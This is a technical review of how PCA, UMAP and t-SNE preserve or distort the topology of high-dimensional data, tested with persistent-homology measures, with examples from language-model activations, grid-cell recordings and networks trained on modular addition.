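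| Measure, using the 10 nearest neighbours in the picture | t-SNE and UMAP | Flat PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cell type predicted correctly from the neighbours | above 90% | below 62% |
| Neighbours that are also among the 10 nearest in the full space | above 15%, but below 40% | below 5% |

Most of a cell's neighbours in a t-SNE or UMAP plot are therefore not its neighbours in the original data, but most are the same type of cell. The original researchers had derived many of the cell types by clustering, which might favour pictures with clear clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated cells with known types, and reached the same conclusion.

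The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Lause and colleagues accept that the plots distort distances, advise against using them for quantitative analysis, and say researchers should check any finding in the full data. They defend the plots as a source of hypotheses. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) takes the same position and gives examples, including a plot of scientific abstracts that revealed unexpected clusters of retracted papers.

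The results support a narrower use for curved representations than for cell types. If a picture split the year into 12 islands, one per month, each point's neighbours would predict its month correctly, even if the islands were in random order. High label accuracy is therefore evidence that the months are distinct, but not that they form a ring.

### Two pictures of language models

In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) used PCA and UMAP on activations collected while GPT-2 Large and LLaMa-7B processed text from old books. They compared the outputs of attention, which moves information between positions in the text, with those of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. In the middle layers, both methods placed the two sets of outputs in different regions.

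The team averaged the activations over text samples before plotting them with PCA. For UMAP, they used individual activations and cosine distance, fitting the method to 100,000 activations and plotting 500,000 others. Because the team treated the data so differently, a separation that appears in both pictures is unlikely to come from the faults of one method. However, PCA had already reduced the LLaMa activations from 4,096 dimensions to 512, so any information lost in that step would be missing from both LLaMa pictures.

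Ning and colleagues used only PCA to study how the models represent position in a text, because UMAP does not preserve geometric shapes well. They plotted all 15 pairs of the first six components. GPT-2's activations formed clear waves in every pair, consistent with earlier reports of a helix. LLaMa's formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud. GPT-2's activations clearly reflect the order of positions, but any smoothly ordered data would produce waves in many components, so these plots alone can't establish a particular shape.

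### Fitting a shape chosen in advance

A researcher who already suspects a particular shape can test it directly. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, do this with a linear projection that uses labels. If two dates are a fraction δ of a year apart, counted the shorter way round, a circle of radius 1 puts them 2 sin(πδ) apart. The method looks for a matrix W that gives the projected activations these distances, by minimising

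Σ (|W(x_i − x_j)|² − d_ij²)²,

where d_ij is the distance that the hypothesis predicts. Other formulas for d_ij describe a line, a semicircle, a logarithmic line or a set of equally distant clusters. The fit score comes from activations that the method did not use to find W.

Dates fitted a circle best in nearly every model they tried from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. When the prompt asked who was born in a particular season, the activations at the end of the prompt fitted clusters better. Durations from one day to four years fitted a logarithmic line. For cities, a sphere scored 2.14 to 2.29 in three models, and the best alternative scored 1.98 to 2.12 (higher is better). The team used three dimensions because a flat picture could not have shown the whole sphere.

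Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether the models use these projections. At the first layer of a Llama model, they added noise to the date or time in the prompt, only along the directions that W had picked out. Accuracy fell even when this subspace had only two dimensions, whereas noise in random subspaces had no detectable effect until the subspaces had about 100 dimensions. This is good evidence that the directions matter, though noise that damages a ring would also damage any other arrangement in the same plane.

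Because the method uses labels, it may find the expected shape in data that lacks it. Twelve equidistant months contain no ring, yet one linear projection of them shows a perfect one. Scoring new prompts would not expose this problem if they mention the same 12 months. A stricter test is to fit W on 10 months and check whether the other two land in their gaps on the ring. The team ran a control with shuffled labels. On the duration task, the straight-line hypothesis scored 2.17 to 2.60 with the true labels and 0.47 to 0.52 with shuffled ones, so the method does not fit arbitrary labels equally well. But rival shapes often had similar scores, and the method can compare only the shapes on its list.

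Researchers at Goodfire compared the evolutionary relationships between species with distances along a curved manifold in the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. This comparison needs no flat picture, but if the distances come from a neighbour graph, one false link could shorten many of them, as in Isomap. The result should therefore be checked with different numbers of neighbours.

### When the pictures disagree

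In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of PCA and UMAP disagreeing. They studied a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. For each of 260,000 tokens in context, they measured how the prediction of that token responded to small changes in each head's weights. Each point in their cloud is therefore a list of 16 sensitivities, not an activation.

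The UMAP plot showed a long body and a separate fin of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens. In a plot of the first three principal components, which held 98.4 per cent of the variance, there was no fin, and the same tokens formed a dense cluster inside the body. UMAP might have split a continuous cluster, or PCA might have discarded the directions that separated the fin.

Wang and colleagues varied UMAP's neighbour number from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear at every setting. The fin appeared at every setting, and also in three other models trained from different random starts. UMAP could still make the same error in every run, so the 16 original measurements provide more important evidence. They showed that the heads' average sensitivities changed with the number of preceding spacing tokens. The fin therefore reflects a real difference, which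 probably lies in the fourth and later components.

Ning and colleagues found a case where UMAP was wrong. Some of their LLaMa plots had a few outliers so distant that all the other points were squeezed into a small area. UMAP placed two of these outliers, from different texts, almost on top of each other, even though they were nearly orthogonal before UMAP, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The team spent a day adjusting the settings and could not eliminate the outliers, but the separation between attention and MLP outputs appeared in every run.

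The PCA picture was misleading in one of these cases and the UMAP picture in the other, and in both it took a measurement outside the pictures to find out. The right measurement depends on what the pictures disagree about:

| PCA plot | Nonlinear embedding | Possible errors | Measurement in the full space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups touch | The groups are apart | PCA merged them, or the embedding tore continuous data | The gap between the groups, compared with the spacing within each |
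| A closed ring | An arc with two ends | PCA shows an open spring from its end, or the embedding cut a loop | The distance between the two ends, compared with a typical step along the curve |
| No hole | A hole | PCA flattened a loop, or repulsion opened a gap | The length of the loop's bar in persistent homology |
| Two groups are apart | The groups touch | The embedding merged them, or PCA left out points that connect them | The shortest chain of small steps from one group to the other |

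In the last row, the gap between the groups is real if both methods used the same coordinates, because PCA never lengthens a distance. But two distant groups can still be opposite ends of one continuous manifold.

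## Measuring what a projection has kept

Comparing the bars of the activations with the bars of their projection can test a single PCA plot, without a second picture. The check has four steps:

1. Compute the bars of the point cloud from distances in the full space.
2. Compute the bars of the same points from their distances in the picture.
3. Match the two sets of bars and measure how far their ends have moved.
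4. Trace the largest changes back to the points that cause them.

If the cloud is too large, both calculations must use the same subsample, because two different subsamples would give different bars even if the projection changed nothing.

### Distances between diagrams

The third step needs a measure of how far the bars have moved. For two paired bars, the shift is the change in birth or the change in death, whichever is larger. The bottleneck distance from the stability theorem is the largest shift under the best matching, with an unpaired bar counting as half its length. The Wasserstein distance adds up the shifts instead:

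W_q = min (Σ shift^q)^(1/q),

where the minimum is over all matchings and q is usually 2. The bottleneck distance registers only the worst change, while the Wasserstein distance also grows when many bars change slightly. Rieck and Leitte (2015), in *Persistent Homology for the Evaluation of Dimensionality Reduction Schemes*, found the bottleneck distance too coarse in practice and used the Wasserstein distance with q = 2.

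The curve (3 cos t, 2 sin 2t, 0.5 sin t), which PCA draws as a figure eight, has these loop bars when densely sampled:

| Loop bar | Full space | PCA plane | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to about 2.4 | 0 to about 2.4 | below 0.1 |
| Second | 1 to about 2.4 | 0 to about 2.4 | 1 |

The bottleneck distance is 1. Leaving the second bars unpaired would give a larger distance, because half the length of the picture's second bar is 1.2. The Wasserstein distance is also about 1, since only one bar changed much.

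Both distances depend on the units. May, Krishnamoorthy and Gambill (2023), in *A Normalized Bottleneck Distance on Persistence Diagrams and Homology Preservation*, give the example of a loop in a box 200 units wide that UMAP reduced to a circle of radius about 1. The plot preserved the loop, but the bottleneck distance was large because the plot was so much smaller. They therefore divide each cloud by its diameter, the largest distance between any two of its points, before comparing the bars. The figure-eight curve has a diameter of 6.25 both before and after projection, so its normalised distance is 0.16. This step is necessary for t-SNE and UMAP plots, which have an arbitrary scale, but not for PCA plots, which keep the original units.

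If theory or the task fixes the shape in advance, a simpler score is the Betti-number error, the difference between the number of holes in the picture and the known number. The figure eight has two loops and the original curve has one, so the error is 1. This score needs a rule for which bars to count. Kolpakov and Rivin (2026), in *DiRe*, count every bar at least 30 per cent as long as the longest. For this curve, that rule finds two loops even in the full space, where the longest bar has length 2.4 and the second 1.4. Computing the error in both the full space and the picture therefore helps separate errors caused by the projection from those caused by the counting rule.

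### A certificate from the largest residual

For a linear projection, the residuals give an upper bound on the damage, so no bars have to be computed. Let r be the largest distance of any point from the projection plane. Projecting moves each point by at most r, so by the stability theorem the ends of matched bars move by at most 2r. Half the length of any unmatched bar is also at most 2r, so every bar longer than 4r has a counterpart in the projection. Kolpakov and Rivin (2025) derive the 2r limit for PCA this way in *Dimensionality reduction for homological stability and global structure preservation*.

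On the figure-eight curve, r is 0.5, so no bar end can move by more than 1. The birth of the second loop moves from 1 to 0, which is exactly the limit. The first loop's bar is longer than 4r = 2, so it must have a counterpart in the picture. Likewise, both bars in the picture are longer than 2, so both must have counterparts in the data. The second hole in the figure eight therefore reflects a real feature of the data, where two strands of the curve pass within 1 unit of each other.

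The threshold can be halved, because a linear projection never lengthens a distance. Suppose a loop is born at scale b and dies at scale d in the full space. None of its edges gets longer in the picture, so the same closed chain exists there at scale b. If triangles fill it in the picture at scale s, the same triangles exist in the full space by scale s + 2r, so s must be at least d − 2r. A loop whose bar is longer than 2r therefore stays open in the picture for some range of scales, and it passes through the same points in the same order. The ellipse with half-axes of 10 and 1 shows that the threshold can't go lower. Its loop bar runs from 0 to 2, which is exactly 2r, and the loop vanishes when PCA projects it onto the long axis.

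Explained variance puts no useful limit on r, because it fixes only the mean squared residual. Suppose 10 of 1,000 activations form a ring in the discarded directions, with a radius equal to the root-mean-square distance of the whole cloud from its centre. If the other 990 lie in the plane, the projection keeps 99 per cent of the variance but can still collapse the ring to a point. May and colleagues use the discarded eigenvalues to prove a limit on the bottleneck distance, but they don't divide the covariance matrix by the number of points, so the limit grows with the sample size. For 1,000 points on the figure-eight curve, it is 15.8, more than twice the curve's diameter.

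The largest residual can also be too pessimistic. In 3,000 dimensions, independent noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate leaves every point about 55σ from the plane, so even the lower threshold is 110σ. A ring with a radius of 60σ would look clean in the picture, but its bar is too short to pass. Failing the certificate is therefore a reason to compute the bars in both spaces, not evidence of damage.

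Nelson and Luo (2022), in *Topology-Preserving Dimensionality Reduction via Interleaving Optimization*, give a rule for selecting among the computed bars. If ε is the bottleneck distance between the two diagrams, they accept only bars in the picture that are longer than 2ε. They prove that every accepted bar has a counterpart in the data, and that every bar in the data longer than 4ε has a counterpart that the rule accepts.

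Nelson and Luo tried the rule on 72 photographs of a tomato, taken every 5 degrees as it turned through a full circle. The image data contain one large loop. In a flat PCA plot, the longest loop bar was 4.9, below the threshold of 21.7, so the loop did not pass. They then reduced the images to ten principal components and searched for a flat projection of these that made ε small. Its longest loop bar was 9.2, just above the threshold of 9.1, so there was a better linear view than the one PCA gave. Isomap also failed, with a bar of 114 and a threshold of 217. That failure may be weak evidence about the loop, because Isomap plots path lengths, which are much larger than the straight-line distances in the original data.

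### The same loop or a different one

A persistence diagram records when holes appear and vanish but not which points surround them. If an embedding placed the 12 months on a ring in alphabetical order, with the same spacing as before, the diagrams would be identical and the bottleneck distance would be zero. A linear projection can also replace one loop with another. Suppose a cloud contains a ring of months and, some distance away, one turn of a shallow spring. Projecting onto a plane that shows the ring from its edge and the spring from its end flattens the ring and closes the spring into a loop, so there is one loop both before and after. A fold can also leave every count unchanged, as in the doubled ring of months.

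Nelson and Luo warn that their matching is purely algebraic and does not guarantee any natural map between the two spaces. The argument for bars longer than 2r does identify the loop, but only for linear projections. All other cases need a check on the points themselves.

One such check uses a representative cycle, a closed chain of edges that goes round the hole. Software can list the points on this chain in the full space, and the researcher can test whether the same chain still surrounds a hole in the picture. Many chains go round the same hole, so two programs may list different points for it.

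Circular coordinates avoid that ambiguity by giving every point an angle. The researcher computes the angles once from the full space and once from the picture, then plots one set against the other. If the picture has kept the loop, both angles complete one full turn together. Colouring the picture by the full-space angle also shows where the picture folds. At the crossing of the figure eight, two points drawn on the same spot have full-space angles half a turn apart.

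The bars give another way to find the points responsible, because each birth or death happens at the scale where a particular pair of points becomes joined. For the second loop of the figure-eight curve, that pair is the two points that merge at the crossing.

### Representation Topology Divergence

Serguei Barannikov and collaborators developed Representation Topology Divergence (RTD), which uses the pairing between points in the full space and points in the picture. It starts from two tables of distances between the same points, w in the full space and w̃ in the picture. A third table lists the smaller of the two distances for each pair, so at any scale its complex contains every edge that exists in either space. The method then doubles the set of points and sets the distances between the copies so that the topological features this combined complex shares with the complex of w cancel.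 The remaining bars represent the differences, and RTD is the sum of their lengths.

*Learning Topology-Preserving Data Representations* (Trofimov, Cherniavskii and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two clouds of seven points, A and B. In B, an edge between points 4 and 7 connects point 4 to a group of three others at scale 0.53. The same edge appears in A only at 0.57, which produces a bar from 0.53 to 0.57. The edge shows which points are involved.

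If RTD is zero in both directions and for every kind of hole, the two clouds have the same bars and their holes are in the same places. The alphabetical ring of months fails this test even though its diagram is perfect. No bar in the RTD comparison can be longer than the largest change in any distance, so the limit for a PCA plot is again 2r. On the figure-eight curve, the comparison has a bar from 0 to 1 for the loop that closes too early in the picture.

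The calculation measures what the combined complex adds to one of the two clouds, so its result depends on which cloud it starts from. The usual score averages both directions. A linear projection never lengthens a distance, so the combined complex is the same as the picture's, and the direction that starts from the picture always gives zero. Averaging therefore needlessly halves the score. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (Wang and Hu, 2026) proposes a symmetric version that compares the edges present in either cloud with those present in both. For a linear projection, this version gives the score from the non-zero direction without halving it.

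RTD can be non-zero even when no hole has changed. A faster variant, RTD-lite, compares only connected pieces. It takes the length of the shortest network that links all the points in the full space and subtracts the length of the shortest such network in the combined table. When the four-dimensional loop of months from the first section is projected onto the familiar ring, the distance between neighbouring months falls from 0.720 to 0.518. Eleven links connect all the months, so RTD-lite is about 11 × (0.720 − 0.518), or 2.2. This score comes entirely from shrinkage, because the projection keeps the hole and every month's neighbours.

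Researchers usually divide each table by a high quantile of its distances first, but Wang and Hu point out that this can't remove every effect of scale. The sum also grows with the number of points, and a few very long bars can dominate it. For comparisons between datasets, they suggest a score between −1 and 1 that compares only the order in which groups of points merge. The score doesn't measure the size of the changes or detect loops, so it can't replace the bars for checking whether a ring survived.

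Researchers have also used RTD for purposes other than checking pictures. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes experiments on two image classifiers in which the RTD between a network's current activations and its final ones fell as training progressed. Trofimov and colleagues trained an autoencoder to reduce RTD directly. For data consisting of eleven 100-dimensional spheres, one enclosing the other ten, its three-dimensional picture preserved the nesting better than pictures from the other methods they tried, including t-SNE and UMAP.

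### Neighbours and distances

*Agreement Analysis of Quality Measures for Dimensionality Reduction* (Rieck and Leitte, 2017) points out that most quality measures for embeddings concentrate on a single aspect. Persistence bars measure holes, so checking for merged points, torn neighbourhoods and stretched distances requires other measures.

Trustworthiness measures whether neighbours in the picture are neighbours in the data. For N points and k neighbours each, it is

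T = 1 − 2/(Nk(2N − 3k − 1)) · Σ (ρ_ij − k).

The sum runs over every pair in which j is among the k nearest points to i in the picture but not in the full space, and ρ_ij is the rank of j by distance from i in the full space. Trustworthiness therefore falls most when the picture merges points that are far apart in the full space. Continuity uses the same formula with the two spaces exchanged, so it falls when the picture tears true neighbours apart.

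In the doubled ring of months, each month's nearest neighbour in the picture is the month half a year away, which is the farthest in the full space. With k = 1, trustworthiness is therefore 0, the worst possible value, even though the picture has the correct number of holes. A single crossing lowers trustworthiness much less. With 100 evenly spaced points on the figure-eight curve and k = 4, it stays above 0.99 because only about ten points have false neighbours. Like explained variance, the average can hide a fold, so it is better to look at each point's score.

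Geodesic-distance correlation compares path lengths through a neighbour graph in the full space with straight-line distances in the picture. For the months, the correlation is 0.97 with the familiar ring and −0.40 with the doubled one. Even a perfect ring scores below 1, because straight-line distance levels off towards the far side. A rank correlation would give it exactly 1. Like Isomap, this measure is vulnerable to false links in the graph.

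| Measure | Damage it detects | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Distant parts merged | One crossing in a large cloud |
| Continuity | Neighbours torn apart | Merging |
| Geodesic-distance correlation | Long distances distorted | Folds that affect few pairs |
| Bottleneck or Wasserstein distance | Holes gained, lost or resized | One loop replaced by another of the same size |
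| RTD | Holes changed or moved to other points | Little, but shrinkage alone also raises it |

### Benchmarks for embeddings

In a 2015 paper, Rieck and Leitte made an early attempt to rank embeddings with persistent homology. They estimated the density of points around each point, in the data and in each picture, and tracked how the dense regions joined as the density threshold changed, without counting loops. They scored each picture by the Wasserstein distance between its persistence diagram and the data's. They then assigned each matched pair's contribution to that distance to the points in the corresponding region, which produced a map of where the picture was unreliable.

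On the Swiss roll, Isomap scored 2.34, t-SNE 2.78 and PCA 3.49 (lower is better). Isomap and PCA had similar density histograms, but the map of costs showed the overlapping layers in the PCA plot. On the 698 face images that Isomap had originally organised by pose and lighting, multidimensional scaling scored best, at 1.65, while Isomap scored between 3.55 and 5.07. Isomap may still have recovered the pose better, because the score measures how well a picture preserves density, not how well it preserves the manifold.

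Kolpakov and Rivin developed DiRe, an embedding method that pulls neighbours together and pushes randomly chosen points apart. In their 2026 paper, they argue that scores based on shared neighbours reward copying noise. In a noisy sample, which points are nearest depends partly on chance, so a picture that reproduces the noise scores higher than one that smooths it out.

The evidence comes from noisy samples of a figure eight, which has two loops. With little noise, the samples and all the embeddings had about two loops. At the highest noise level, the samples had 38.4 on average, UMAP's pictures had 7.7, and DiRe's had 2.5 or 3.0, depending on the starting positions. UMAP clearly kept more accidental loops than DiRe, but the experiment didn't score how well either method kept neighbours, so it supports the argument only indirectly. The counting rule may also exaggerate the effect. It counts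 loops whose bars are at least 30 per cent as long as the longest bar. Noise narrows the two real holes, so accidental loops can meet that threshold with shorter bars.

Kolpakov and Rivin then tuned DiRe on 11 datasets, aiming for accurate labels and a low Betti-number error. They measured the error on two test shapes, the noisy figure eight and a torus. Every search found settings with an error of 0, whereas UMAP's error was 5. On seven datasets, some DiRe setting beat UMAP on both criteria. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because UMAP ran with default settings while DiRe was tuned on the same two shapes used to score it. The test shapes were also the same for all 11 datasets, so UMAP's error of 5 is a single result rather than 11. When DiRe's settings were chosen for accuracy alone, its error reached 13. No flat picture can show a whole torus without merging or tearing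 it, so a picture with exactly two holes is not necessarily faithful.

Another comparison of the methods used 723,457 scientific papers, each represented by 384 numbers. Connected pieces and loops were counted at each scale, both in the pictures and in the original data, and the resulting curves were compared. With 16 neighbours, UMAP's curve was 2.7 times as far from the original data's as DiRe's was for connected pieces, and 4.2 times as far for loops. With eight neighbours, the two methods were about equal for loops.

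Their earlier paper, since revised, shows how much such rankings depend on scaling. When they scaled every cloud to the same diameter, DiRe again beat UMAP, but a flat PCA plot was slightly better than DiRe for pieces and about equal to it for loops. When they scaled by the 99th percentile of distances instead, which reduces the influence of extreme points, DiRe and UMAP tied for pieces and t-SNE beat both. The normalised bottleneck distance was nearly the same for every method, so it could not rank them.

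Li (2026), in *CHARM*, separates the topological result from the picture. The method builds a graph of near neighbours and merges linked points only where a test proves that merging them can't change the graph's holes. It then finds loops and voids in the compressed graph at increasing scales, checks algebraically that nothing fills them, and marks the corresponding data points in a flat picture.

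These certificates apply to holes in the compressed structure, not to the flat picture, so the method can report features that no flat picture can show. For two separate spheres, it found two voids and assigned 796 points to one and 802 to the other. For two intersecting spheres, it found three voids, which is correct because the spheres enclose three regions: the overlap and the rest of each sphere. PCA showed only two overlapping circles.

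The guarantee is weaker when going from the compressed structure back to the original distances. Even if the compression distorts no distances, a hole is guaranteed to have a counterpart in the original cloud only if its death-to-birth ratio exceeds 9. The marked points belong to merged groups that form a closed chain, but the points themselves may not form one in the original cloud.

Li also scored the flat pictures on 22 datasets. On the 13 artificial ones, PCA had the highest continuity of the five methods (0.968) but low trustworthiness (0.869), while t-SNE scored 0.960 and 0.989. PCA places distant points together, which lowers trustworthiness, and t-SNE separates neighbours, which lowers continuity. On the nine real datasets, CHARM had the smallest diagram distances, but its bottleneck distance for loops was only slightly below PCA's (0.103 against 0.105). Across all 22 datasets, PCA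 had the lowest bottleneck distance for loops. CHARM adjusts its picture to match the same diagrams used for scoring, and Li had used all 22 datasets during development.

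## Tests on representations whose shape is known in advance

All of these scores measure a picture against the bars of the full space, so they can't test whether those bars describe the representation correctly. For most networks, nobody has an independent way to know the representation's shape. But in a few systems, theory or the design of the task determines the shape before anyone collects data, so researchers can check both the picture and the bars against it.

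### Why grid cells should form a torus

A grid cell fires at many places on the floor, arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. Grid cells belong to groups called modules. *Hexagons all the way down* explains that the cells in a module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in phase, which is how far each cell's pattern is shifted.

The activity of the whole module therefore repeats across the floor. One tile of the pattern contains every possible state, and the module is in the same state at matching points on opposite edges of the tile. Joining the opposite edges gives a torus.

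The same description predicts how many dimensions the torus needs. An idealised grid cell's firing rate is the sum of three plane waves whose directions are 60 degrees apart. Let u and v be the phases of the two outer waves at the animal's position. The middle wave then has phase u + v, and a cell shifted by p and q fires at a rate that follows

cos(u − p) + cos(v − q) + cos(u + v − p − q).

Expanding the cosines shows that each cell's activity is a weighted sum of the same six functions: the cosine and sine of u, of v and of u + v. The module's activity therefore has only six dimensions, however many cells it contains. If the cells' phases are evenly spread, each dimension holds a sixth of the variance. Six principal components would then keep the torus intact, but a two-dimensional plot would show only a third of the variance and a three-dimensional plot would show half.

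Theories of how the brain produces grid cells differ on when the torus should appear. In a continuous attractor network, connections between the cells restrict their activity to a continuous family of patterns, whatever the external input, so the torus should persist when the animal changes environment or falls asleep. In feedforward models, each cell's pattern comes from its inputs. These models can also produce a torus in an exploring animal, but they don't predict that the same torus will persist during sleep.

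### The torus awake and asleep

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) tested these predictions in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, using recordings from three rats. They identified six modules and left out cells that also responded strongly to head direction. For one module of 149 cells, they reduced the firing rates to six principal components and used UMAP to draw these in three dimensions, which produced a picture that looked like a doughnut. As the rat walked, the activity moved smoothly over the doughnut's surface, and each cell fired in a single patch of it.

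It would be easy to assume that the team counted the holes in this doughnut, especially since the main text describes the six-dimensional data as an intermediate step in UMAP. The methods section shows that they did not. They computed the bars as follows:

1. Sample the smoothed firing rates every 50 milliseconds and keep the 15,000 moments with the highest average activity.
2. Standardise the rates and reduce them to six principal components.
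3. Thin the cloud to 1,200 points, favouring points with many close neighbours.
4. Calculate UMAP's neighbour weights for these points and use the negative logarithm of each weight as a distance.
5. Compute the bars from these distances with Ripser.

PCA came before the homology calculation, which took only the measure of closeness from UMAP. The bars therefore don't depend on the three-dimensional layout, but an error in the six principal components would affect both the bars and the picture.

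While the rats explored an open box, all six modules had the bars of a torus: one piece, two loops and one void. These bars were longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. Each shuffle shifted every cell's activity by a different random time, which preserved its firing pattern but broke its coordination with the other cells. The torus bars also appeared when the rats ran on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the grid patterns of individual cells. They appeared in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep.

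One module failed only in slow-wave sleep, and its torus appeared once the team restricted the analysis to 69 cells that tend to fire in bursts. Another failed in both kinds of sleep. Gardner and colleagues suggest that its 72 cells may have been too few, but a module with only 65 cells passed both tests. The mixture of cell types may matter more, since the two modules that failed had the most cells of a type that often responds to head direction.

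A torus has Betti numbers (1, 2, 1), but so does a sphere with two loops attached, so these numbers alone don't prove that a shape is a torus. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* states the conditions under which homology is enough to identify a torus: the shape must look two-dimensional around every point, have no edges or singular points, and be orientable, meaning that a consistent clockwise direction exists over the whole surface.

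Gardner and colleagues also calculated an angle, called a circular coordinate, from each of the two long loop bars and used the pair to place the activity at each moment on the torus. The two angles increased along directions 60 degrees apart on the floor, as they must for a hexagonal pattern. Most cells fired at a single location on the torus, and these locations stayed similar across conditions. A cell's location moved by 31.5 degrees on average between the open box and the track, compared with 135.8 degrees when the team paired cells at random, and by about 30 degrees between waking and sleep. This similarity is evidence that the cells formed the same torus in each condition, which the bars alone could not show because unrelated tori can have identical bars.

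The sleep results are more informative than the waking ones. If every cell has a perfectly regular hexagonal map, the average activity at each place must form a torus, whatever circuit produced the maps. The waking results therefore mainly test whether the method can find a torus that should be there. During sleep the animal isn't moving around the box, so its path can't produce the shape.

*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, a later study, supports this conclusion by finding the torus in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed. Smooth activity that only followed position along one line would trace a curve, not a surface with a void. The study also found a three-dimensional torus in grid cells that respond to head direction, which adds a third angle to the two for position. Mixing these cells with ordinary grid cells can obscure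 the two-dimensional torus.

### A torus that depends on the preparation

Although topology can count holes without a projection, Gardner and colleagues concluded that some reduction was necessary to demonstrate the torus firmly in these recordings. They repeated the calculation with different numbers of principal components and found the clearest torus with six. The later components had little relation to the animal's position, so they mostly added noise to the distances.

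Choosing the number of components that shows the clearest torus could bias the result. This is less of a concern because theory also predicts six components, and the shuffled data went through the same steps without producing comparable bars. Still, the result applies to the six-dimensional projection, and the bars were less clear in the original space of 149 firing rates.

Thinning 15,000 points to 1,200 could also affect the bars. Instead of thinning a large cloud, Scoccola, Lim and Harrington (2025), in *Cover Learning for Large-Scale Topology Representation*, propose covering it with overlapping patches and recording which patches overlap. If the patches and their overlaps have no holes, this record has the same holes as the underlying shape, and it can be much smaller than a Vietoris–Rips complex.

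di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, reanalysed the rat recordings and replaced the yes-or-no test with a score. They compare the loop bars with an idealised version in which the two longest keep their length and all the others shrink to the length of the shortest. The score is 1 minus a normalised bottleneck distance between the two sets, so an ideal torus scores 1. They score the void bars in the same way, keeping only the longest.

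Recordings that had passed the original test generally scored above 0.6 for both loops and voids, but scores varied considerably between modules. The module that had failed in both kinds of sleep scored low for loops even when the rat was awake, because it had several loop bars of similar length. Adding the cells that respond to head direction reduced another module's loop score to 0.25, although it roughly doubled the number of cells.

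The torus is usually easier to detect with more cells. di Sarra and colleagues cite simulations by Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021) in which grid cells fired independently of one another. Larger populations were more likely to show the torus, and it was easier to detect when the grid spacing was smaller, because more repeats of the pattern fit in the box. The recordings showed the same effect of population size but not of spacing. Among the modules compared, the one with the smallest spacing needed more cells than the one with the largest to reach the same score.

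In one test, researchers moved each spike (a single firing of a cell) by a small random time. Shifts below about 100 milliseconds made little difference, but somewhere between 100 and 500 milliseconds, depending on the module, the torus disappeared from the bars. The hexagonal maps barely changed, because a rat takes three to five seconds to move from one of a cell's firing places to the next.

The bars can therefore fail to show a torus even when the hexagonal map is clear. The averaged activity at each place still has the symmetry of a torus after the shifts, but the bars are computed from activity at individual moments, which is much noisier. If the bars show no torus in such data, the method may have missed one that exists.

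di Sarra and colleagues attribute the effect to brain rhythms with periods of about 125 and 250 milliseconds. They simulated cells that fired independently at rates set by the animal's position. The bars resembled the real ones much more closely when the firing rates also rose and fell with these rhythms. The simulated cells had no connections, so this result also confirms that a torus in waking data is weak evidence for an attractor network. It does not explain why cells keep their places on the torus during sleep.

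### When the network flattens the torus itself

In artificial networks, researchers can examine the response to every possible input. Modular addition is a popular task for this purpose. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to 58, which makes only 3,481 possible inputs, and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. Trained networks typically place the numbers on circles, with a at the angle θₐ = 2πfa/59 for some whole-number frequency f. A network usually learns several frequencies, and each neuron in its first layer responds mainly to one of them.

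In 2023, Zhong and colleagues argued that networks with different forms of attention learn different methods, which they named Clock and Pizza. A Clock network adds the two angles, so its results lie on a circle. A Pizza network, much like the one Kitouni and colleagues described, adds the two points on the circle as vectors, so its results fill a disc whose slices correspond to answers. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, concluded that both kinds of network use essentially the same shapes.

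Their argument starts from an earlier finding that the input to a first-layer neuron, before the neuron's nonlinear step, is approximately

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ),

where training determines the phases φ and ψ. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, this becomes

cos φ (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) − sin φ (sin θₐ + sin θ_b).

Every neuron is then a weighted sum of the two expressions in brackets, so the activations of all the neurons with that frequency span only two dimensions. The points (cos θₐ + cos θ_b, sin θₐ + sin θ_b) fill a disc of radius 2. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons need four functions, the cosine and sine of each angle, and the activations form a torus in four dimensions. The paper's theorem states that, with probability one, a group of neurons that meets its assumptions has one of these two shapes. The circle of the Clock method can't occur in the first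 layer under those assumptions.

The design of the network largely determines which shape appears. A network that adds the vectors for a and b before the first layer can't treat the two numbers differently, so the phases must be equal. A network that places the vectors side by side has separate weights for each number and can learn different phases. PCA of one trained network of each design agreed with the theory:

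| How the network combines a and b | Variance in the leading components | First-layer shape |
|---|---|---|
| Adds their vectors | over 99% in two | disc |
| Uniform attention ("Pizza") | over 99% in two | disc |
| Learned attention ("Clock") | over 99% in two | disc |
| Places the vectors side by side | about 25% in each of four | torus |

A flat plot of a torus can have exactly the same outline as this disc, as the earlier torus example showed. Explained variance distinguishes them here because a flat plot captures only half of the torus's variance but all of the disc's, and theory rules out any other shape. The first three networks have already flattened the torus, and the PCA picture accurately shows the resulting disc.

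The phases match only approximately in the attention networks. If φ and ψ differ by a random angle of typical size δ, centred on zero, the other two dimensions hold about sin²(δ/2) of the variance, so one per cent of the variance corresponds to a difference of about 11 degrees. Strictly speaking, the activations form a very thin torus. The inputs (a, b) and (b, a), which share a position in the disc, are separated in the full space by at most a tenth of the disc's width. Sharing a position is harmless for this task because a + b equals b + a.

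The centre of the disc is a more serious problem for the network. Any pair of numbers with nearly opposite angles lands there, whatever their sum, and the neurons for that frequency respond only weakly. Other frequencies give the same two numbers different angles, so the network can still use them to tell the answers apart.

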